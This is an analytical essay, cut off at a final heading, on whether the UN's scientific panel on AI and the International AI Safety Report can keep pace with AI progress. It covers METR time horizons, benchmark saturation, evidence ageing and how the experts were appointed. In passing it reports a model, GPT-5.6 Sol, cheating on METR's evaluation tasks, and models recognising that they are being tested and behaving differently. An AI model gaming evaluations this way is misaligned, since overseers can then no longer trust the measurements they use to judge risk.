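# International scientific panels on AI: whether they can keep pace, and how to tell if one is obsolete

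## What the AI panels are and what they are asked to do

International scientific panels on AI are groups of experts whom governments have asked to report regularly on what AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well anyone can limit that harm. The two that matter most are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The UN Panel has 40 experts and works under a United Nations mandate of August 2025. Governments commissioned the Safety Report, a series chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, after a 2023 summit in Britain. Both publish roughly once a year. AI systems change much faster than that, so it is unclear whether the panels can keep up, or how anyone would notice if one had stopped being useful.

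### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research for decision-makers, without running new experiments. The experts judge how far to trust the findings and describe where researchers agree, where they disagree, and what is still unknown.

One reason not to rely on civil servants reading the research themselves is that studies conflict. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compares two findings about jobs. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Whether a labour minister was alarmed would depend on which study they had read. The panel took the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects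 under different institutions, a judgement that neither study supports alone.

Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the UN Panel, and 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The companies that build the models largely design the safety tests too, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A state with no specialists therefore has to rely on the developers' account or on that of a better-equipped state. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the UN Panel says the panel exists partly to give every member state the same assessment at the same time, so that none comes to a negotiation knowing less than the rest.

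This work is useful only if readers trust the people who do it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The usual remedy is to keep the people who assess apart from the people who regulate. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces that arrangement to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955. The committee evaluates doses and effects but sets no limits. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its evaluations when they write standards. Both AI bodies copy this division of labour.

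AI also presents governments with what both bodies call the evidence dilemma. If governments act now, on weak evidence, they may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for good evidence, it may come too late to use. An assessment can ease the dilemma by getting more out of the existing evidence, but only if it arrives before they decide.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, has the 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, gives the term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed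 and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who now leads both bodies, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

The General Assembly expects the UN Panel to present one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" at a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. Members may add thematic briefs, which are short reports on single issues, whenever they think it necessary. The co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year.

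The most important word here is "non-prescriptive". The UN Panel may tell governments how well a safeguard performs, or what will probably happen without it, but it may not tell them to adopt it. Some of its sponsors plainly want more. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the first update, on 19 June 2026. The delegate speaking for the developing countries' bloc asked whether the coming report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the text of the resolution does not allow. The European Union's delegate asked how the UN Panel would convey a finding that clearly called for government action without overstepping its mandate, a question with no obvious answer.

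The Assembly also limited the work to the non-military domain, so the UN Panel's preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they touch on military matters. This is a large omission because AI has so many military uses, and the panel cannot correct it by working faster.

The Assembly's resolution calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", but the United Nations describes the UN Panel in its FAQ as an "early-warning system". These are different jobs, because a synthesis has to wait until the research has been done, and a warning is most useful before then. A panel could synthesize research very well and still fail to give early warnings.

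The UN Panel's funding and future are not fully secure. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions for the rest. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Although the UN calls the panel a standing mechanism, the Assembly reserved the option of reconsidering the panel's terms at the session that begins in 2027, well before the first members finish serving. Diplomats may therefore have to decide fairly soon whether the panel is worth keeping.

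So far the UN Panel has produced two documents. It released the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Bengio told the General Assembly, in the session that UN Transcripts recorded, that so short a time ruled out a comprehensive report from the start. Seven working groups wrote it. Their subjects were:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
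- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The resulting text covers subjects ranging from scores on mathematics tests to a programme that has screened over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. It represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. Ressa warned the Assembly that 40 people working by consensus move toward the centre, and that governments should therefore read the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

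The second document is a thematic brief on a security breach by AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision). The UN Panel announced the brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and appears to have published no further assessment between then and early December 2026. Its first full report should come in 2027, in time for a meeting in New York, which is scheduled for May according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

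### The Safety Report

The Safety Report is older and has a narrower base. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared six months later with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with more than 100 contributors.

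A team of more than 30 people writes the Safety Report, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Government nominees sit on a separate advisory panel and give technical feedback, which the writers use where they think it appropriate. The UN Panel's 40 appointed members write the text themselves and have to reach broad agreement. Under the principles that the British government published as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), contributors to the Safety Report should work toward consensus, but the report can note the dissent where differences persist. That should save time, though it also leaves more to the judgement of one chair and his writers.

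The sponsor also differs. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British state owns the copyright. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The UN has 193 member states, so most countries had no nominee of their own. The United States, whose developers produced more notable AI models in 2025 than the rest of the world combined, had a nominee for the 2024 interim edition but not for the 2026 edition. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel, but in their personal capacity.

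The Safety Report has a narrower scope than the UN Panel. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and effects on jobs. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. The UN Panel has to cover opportunities as well as risks, and it also looks at narrow systems that do one task. An official who wants to know whether a new chatbot's safeguards can withstand a determined attacker will get more from the Safety Report, while one deciding whether to buy an AI screening tool for rural clinics should probably start with the UN Panel.

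The two bodies are not independent of each other, however, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be. Besides Bengio, three members of the UN Panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) advised on the 2026 Safety Report, as did Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report as a source, for instance on how little outsiders can verify of companies' safety tests.

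### Three speeds, and some terms for measuring them

In the UN Panel's press release (2026) on the preliminary report, Bengio said that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". Most of the problem is a mismatch between three speeds. The speed of the technology is how quickly the abilities of AI systems change. The speed of the assessment is how quickly a panel turns new evidence into a published judgement. The speed of the rules is how quickly governments write, adopt and enforce them.

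A panel that reviews research will always lag behind the technology, since somebody has to study a system before anyone can review the study. The lag is a problem only if it is long enough to mislead the people who write the rules. In June, the European Union's delegate told the co-chairs that AI capabilities were evolving faster than annual reporting cycles, and asked what they planned to publish between reports.

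A report's evidence cut-off is the date after which it includes no new research. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) drew on evidence "published before December 2025". Evidence age is the time between the cut-off and the day somebody uses the report. For that edition, it was more than two months at publication and over a year by early December 2026. Evidence age grows until a new edition replaces the old one, even if nobody has made a mistake, so the evidence in an annual report is usually older when someone uses it than the publication date suggests.

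Old evidence can also pass from one report to another. The UN Panel's preliminary report includes test scores from spring 2026, only a few months old at publication, but anything it took from the Safety Report rested on evidence that was at least seven months old by July.

Response time is the interval between an event becoming public and the panel's published assessment of it. For example, an incident in early December 2025 would have just missed the cut-off for the Safety Report's February 2026 edition. If the next edition appeared in February 2027, and nothing came out in between, the response time would be fourteen months. A panel can have a low evidence age on the day of publication and still have a long response time, because evidence age depends on how fast the authors write, while response time depends mostly on how often they publish. The assessment cycle is the time from one full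 report to the next, which was thirteen months for the Safety Report's two full editions.

A report is out of date when newer evidence has overturned its claims, which happens often. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Anyone still relying on the older figure was wrong by a factor of three. The new edition corrected it, and a series is published partly to make such corrections.

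A panel is obsolete when, even working as designed, it no longer gives decision-makers anything they need and cannot get sooner or better elsewhere. A panel whose reports go out of date every few months can still be the best source its readers have. A panel can also be obsolete when everything it publishes is true, if ministers heard the same thing from their own experts six months earlier. Britain can ask its AI Security Institute, but most countries have no equivalent, so the same report could be redundant for the British government and indispensable to a government that employs no AI specialists.

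## Working out how fast a panel must be

The faster a subject changes, the sooner a panel's evidence about it becomes misleading. Researchers have measured how fast AI is changing, and simple arithmetic converts their measurements into a deadline for updating the evidence. The measurements are less reliable than they look, though, and many of a panel's claims do not depend on them.

### Test scores, and why they stop being useful

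In its preliminary report, released in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI measured progress mainly with benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The panel took these scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

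Percentage scores are awkward for setting a deadline because they stop at 100. The best FrontierMath score had been rising by at least four points a month. At that pace it would have gained the remaining 12 points by about August, a month after the report appeared, and even a large advance after that would not have changed it much. The GPQA Diamond score has even less room to rise. Someone who checks it in a year may find it still at about 95% and conclude that little has happened.

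In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and called one saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

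By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. The rise with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

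The index has a low bar for saturation because its formula uses roughly the square root of the number of questions, so a large test counts as a much smaller one. A test with 2,500 questions and a best score of 45%, like Humanity's Last Exam, would count as saturated if the fifth-best model were within about six points of the best, even though the models still failed more than half the questions. The 42.9% is therefore the share of young tests on which the leading models were too close to rank, and the share that models had mastered is presumably lower. Still, if these 60 tests are typical, a test that a panel adopts today has only about an even chance of separating the best models two annual editions later.

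### How METR measures a time horizon

A measure without a ceiling would be better. The UN Panel used one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long skilled people need to do the task. The panel reported that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

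METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then gives each task to the AI agent six times and fits a curve to the results. If L is the length of a task and p is the agent's chance of completing it, the curve has the form

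p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When L equals h, p is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is the (shorter) length at which the same curve passes 80%. The whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, so only a small part of a panel's delay can come from this step.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

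The success rate also matters a great deal. In August 2025, before the evidence cut-off of the 2026 Safety Report, METR found a 50% horizon for GPT-5 that was more than four times the half-hour the report gave for reliable coding. The difference probably comes from the report's stricter standard of success. A panel that publishes a correct figure without its success rate can mislead readers by months of progress.

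The doubling time has shortened since the early estimates. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and got 196.5 days (6.5 months) for the whole series since 2019, and 130.8 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In July the UN Panel had written that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if the trend continued, and they reached week-long tasks less than five months later.

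### From a doubling time to a deadline

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Evidence that is t months old therefore understates it by that factor. Now suppose a reader can tolerate growth by a factor of k before the old figure becomes misleading. Setting 2^(t/d) equal to k and solving for t gives the greatest allowable evidence age:

t = d × log2(k)

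An official who opens the preliminary report in July 2027, perhaps because the ministry has not yet switched to the next edition, will be reading data from May 2026, which will be 14 months old. If time horizons double every seven months, they will be 4 times as long by then (two doublings), and if they double every four months, about 11 times as long (three and a half doublings).

| Doubling time | Growth over 14 months | Age limit if k = 2 | Age limit if k = 4 | Age limit if k = 10 |
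|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 times | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 11 times | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 15 times | 3.6 months | 7 months | 12 months |

A reader who raises their tolerance from k = 4 to k = 8 gains only one doubling time, which is less than four months at the current rate.

A report's evidence is oldest just before the next edition comes out, when its age equals the time from cut-off to publication plus the whole assessment cycle. That age has to stay within the limit. The UN Panel's newest data were about two months old when it published. For a reader with k = 4, the panel can therefore leave at most 12 months between reports if the doubling time is seven months, six if it is four, and about five at the November rate. A yearly report was just frequent enough at a seven-month doubling time, the slow end of the panel's own range,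 but it is too infrequent now. Faster writing would not fix this, because cutting the two months to one would reduce the evidence's maximum age by only one month, while publishing twice as often would reduce it by six.

The value of k should come from the decision the reader has to make. A government might want extra safeguards in place before agents can do a 40-hour week of software engineering, when its latest report puts the time horizon at 12 hours. It can tolerate growth by a factor of 40/12, or about 3.3, so the report stays usable for 12 months at the slow rate and about seven at d = 4. These numbers are close to what happened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in February 2026. By November the best models had reached about a week, so a government relying on the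 slow rate would have been late.

It makes no sense to choose a k smaller than the measurement error, which is large. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR did not regard any of the three as robust. The UN Panel was finishing its report at the same time, so even an up-to-date figure would have given its readers little information about the exact level.

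The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress at d = 4, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. A panel can therefore be fairly confident about how quickly its figure goes out of date while being quite unsure of the figure itself. Updating the figure every month would then be mostly wasted effort, but updating it every six months would not, because old evidence on a rising trend is too low, whereas measurement error can go either way.

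### Whether the trend will continue

All of this assumes that d stays constant. METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because there was no sign of growth slowing. That is a reason to use the curve for the next few months, but not much of a reason to trust it for years, because a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

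Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, put growth at ten times a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of computing spending. The reasoning is presumably that developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small. METR's November update also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown has not shown up yet.

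Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, 14-month-old data would be wrong by a factor of 128, and the limit for k = 4 would be four months.

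Experts' forecasts are not a safe substitute for new data. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks later, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had come out and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

A panel should therefore recalculate d for every edition, and I would set the timetable by the recent rate rather than the long-run average. If progress then slows, the panel will have published somewhat more often than it needed to, which takes up its members' time. If it plans for a d of seven months and the true value is under four, its readers will base decisions on figures that are off by a factor of several.

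### What a longer time horizon is worth

A fourfold increase in time horizon does not make a system four times as useful or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, so a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" has no clear meaning. He may well be right, but a panel does not need equal units if its readers only need to know whether systems have passed a particular point.

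Direct measurements of usefulness give smaller numbers. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a machine-learning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task, and the speed-up might be larger or smaller for other kinds of work.

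The models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The newest models had nonetheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

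*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, reports the largest gap. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it compares an extrapolation with one company's internal tasks, some of which may have been impossible for anyone. The direction of the gap fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

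Risk, by contrast, can change in jumps. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes a skilled person ten hours, a rise in the time horizon from one hour to four may hardly matter to the network's owner, but a rise from four to sixteen matters a lot. A labour ministry could probably manage with older figures than the formula allows, while a cybersecurity agency might need newer ones.

### Claims that age slowly

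Much of what a panel publishes describes things that change slowly. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. In several steps of the supply chain for AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. These shares will shift, but reversing them would require building a great many data centres and factories.

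The panel's account of the kinds of risk should last too, since new risks mostly add to the list. The panel also criticises testing because models may have memorised the answers, may recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. These criticisms should hold until someone solves the problems, and progress in AI can strengthen them, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol did a few days before the report came out.

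At the other extreme, scores, time horizons and the name of the leading model may last only months. Readers are most likely to be misled by claims that sound general but depend on a fast-changing number. For example, the panel listed "executing complex or multi-step projects" among AI's remaining limitations. How far that holds depends on the time horizon, but the phrase contains no figure or date, so a reader in 2027 may not realize it needs checking.

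One deadline for a whole report is therefore too crude. A panel could review its figures every few months and leave its description of the risks for a year or more. To know whether this schedule was working, it would have to track claim survival, the share of a report's main claims that still hold after a given time.

### What medicine learned about ageing reviews

Medical researchers have done something similar. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the trials of a treatment. The reviews dated from 1995 to 2005, and each assessed a drug, device or procedure using only randomized or nearly randomized trials. The researchers used survival analysis, which doctors normally use to study how long patients live, and treated the first sign that a review needed updating as its "death".

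The researchers divided those signs into two kinds. A quantitative signal was a change in whether a result was statistically significant, or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, for one of the review's primary outcomes or for deaths. A qualitative signal was a substantially different account of how well the treatment worked, new information about harm, or a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

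Half the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% by the day they were published. Only 4% had a signal within a year of the end of the literature search. The gap between 15% and 4% shows how much of a review's useful life had passed before anyone could read it, which is a good reason to count a panel report's age from its evidence cut-off.

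The median life of a review is a poor guide to how often to update it. If reviews fail at a steady rate and their median life is m, a share s of them survives until m × log2(1/s). With m = 5.5 years, 90% of reviews would still be sound after about ten months. The true figure is somewhat lower, because 7% had already failed at publication. So even in medicine, keeping 90% of reviews sound would require rechecking them more than once a year.

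The medical rates themselves do not apply to AI. Unlike drugs, AI systems change while researchers study them, so a finding can remain correct about the model they tested but be useless for the one people now use. A time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches the threshold of 50% growth in about four months, and one that doubles every four months reaches it in a little over two. By the medical standard, the UN Panel's time-horizon figures were close to needing an update on the day it published them.

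The practice of deciding in advance what would justify an update, and then watching for it, does carry over. In the study, reviews whose trials had disagreed showed signs of needing an update at about twice the rate of the rest. This suggests that, even though nothing they measure doubles every four months, the conflicting American and Danish findings on jobs would be an early candidate for the UN Panel to recheck.

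## Appointing the experts

The UN took much longer to appoint the experts on its AI panel than they took to write their first report. Governments decided to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that they adopted on 22 September 2024. The members first met 527 days later, and their preliminary report came out 120 days after that.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
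|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact | – |
| 28 February 2025 | First paper on the panel's terms | 159 |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 179 |
| 25 September 2025 | Call for candidates opens | 30 |
| 31 October 2025 | Call closes | 36 |
| 4 February 2026 | Secretary-General names 40 candidates | 96 |
| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly appoints them | 8 |
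| 3 March 2026 | First meeting | 19 |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report | 120 |

The idea for the panel is older than the Compact. According to Minkara, the UN advisory body that recommended the panel had already spent nearly a year studying gaps in international discussions of AI.

At METR's rate for models since 2023, AI models' time horizons grew about sixteenfold between the Compact and the first meeting. Most of the delay should not recur, since later reports will not have to wait for a founding resolution, but the 140 days between the opening of the call and the appointment will, because all 40 terms end on the same day in February 2029.

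### Drafts, applications and screening

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. According to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, by the civil society project CADE, they issued their first paper in February 2025, after months of consultations. A full draft followed in March, and four revisions between May and July.

Some of the argument had little to do with the panel. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting at which the panel presents its report. Diplomats disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to. In the third revision it was to lead to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and in the fourth to negotiations on a declaration. The final text provides only for consultations. Appointing the experts had to wait while diplomats settled this. Two separate resolutions might have been quicker, but states that cared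 mostly about the Dialogue might then have had less reason to support the panel.

The rules on membership improved during drafting. In June, the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The fourth revision, six weeks later, made disclosure compulsory, excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members from one affiliation. The final text added the limit of two per nationality. It also restored a promise to give governments' nominees "due consideration", which the fourth revision had dropped. This looks like a bargain that let governments nominate candidates while preventing any one government from filling the panel with its own people.

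More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* required a form and a curriculum vitae of at most three pages, and stated that the post was unpaid. *Statement by the Secretary-General* names three reviewers: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reported the list of nominees 96 days after applications closed. That works out at about 27 applications a day, so a much faster choice would probably have required a smaller field.

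### The vote and the American objection

The UN General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but when it considered the 40 proposed experts on 12 February, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

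Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes her as saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". She said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would instead speed up its own innovation and work with "like-minded nations". She also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

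Much of this wrongly treats the panel as a regulator. The United States also did not object strongly enough in August 2025 to force a vote on the resolution. At the same meeting, it did force a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the UN's summary. The fear of authoritarian influence is better founded, since two of the panel's members are Chinese nationals and one is Russian. However, Bengio told the Assembly in June that no single member can veto the majority's view, according to UN Transcripts.

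The strongest complaint is about transparency. The United Nations has published the criteria and the number of applicants, but it does not explain in its FAQ how reviewers ranked candidates or weighed expertise against regional balance. An unsuccessful candidate or a suspicious government cannot work out from this information why the experts were chosen.

The panel's supporters mostly defended its purpose. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted the vote and cited the bloc's earlier demand for a fair role in shaping AI governance. Spain's delegate came closest to answering the charge of overreach, arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that call for frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, asked the panel's members to uphold its scientific excellence and independence.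 China wanted them to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and Iran asked that developing countries be heard. Only Mexico's delegate defended the selection of the members, praising its "solid balance" and the diligence behind it.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained over one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". He works at the bank, Sberbank, but does not run it. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as its managing director of "Human-Centric AI" and as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The worry about his independence is still reasonable.

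The dispute lasted one afternoon, eight days after the nominations, so it barely delayed the panel. But it meant the panel began work despite the declared opposition of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### Quicker ways to choose

A single government can move much faster. Britain appointed Bengio to chair the Safety Report, and the interim edition took about six months, less than a third of the time the UN needed. Kahl (2026) explains in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the chair had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. Those choices did not have to satisfy 193 governments.

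This makes a lot depend on one person and on whoever supervises him. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. It chose Mila for the practical reason that the writers had to answer to the chair and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires. But when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary of it, the minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment took place.

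Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The government says the board plays no part in choosing grants. It did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl regards these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. He is concerned that each institution checks only its own decision, so nobody has to consider how the roles interact. He considers the UN Panel the better example, because reviewers assessed candidates' interests before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as stepping out of a discussion.

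The UN could also keep a roster of experts, drawn from its 2,600 applicants. The World Health Organization already has one and convenes an emergency committee from it when an outbreak occurs, so the slow part of the selection is done in advance. The UN would need to check the experts' declarations regularly, and somebody would have to pick the right people for each question. The co-chairs could do that in days, but this would give them some of the power over membership that the General Assembly kept for itself.

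A panel can also bring in specialists without making them members. The UN Panel may consult outside experts informally, and Bengio told the Assembly that it might set up a mechanism for this. While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a more formal arrangement. A core committee would have no direct ties to industry or government, while each specialist working group could include up to three people with industry ties. In a related submission, the AI Policy Lab (2025), a Swedish research group, proposed working groups that would have rotating leaders and could change with the issues.

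The Oxford arrangement has a clear advantage over the UN's because people from AI companies would contribute what they know without having the last word on the main report. Informal consultation is quicker to arrange, but the UN's disclosure rule covers only candidates and members, not the people they consult. In June, the European Union's delegate asked the co-chairs how they would keep such consultations free of bias, and a phone call to a company's engineer can introduce bias.

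### Regional balance and frontier expertise

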